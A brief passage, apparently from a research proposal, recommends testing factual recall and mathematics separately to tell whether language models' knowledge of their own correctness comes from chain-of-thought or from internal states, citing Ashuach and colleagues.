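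The experiment should test both factual recall and mathematics and report the results separately. Ashuach and colleagues found signs that models have private information about their own correctness only on factual questions, so results from a single model could refute the chain-of-thought explanation for factual recall and the internal-state explanation for mathematics.
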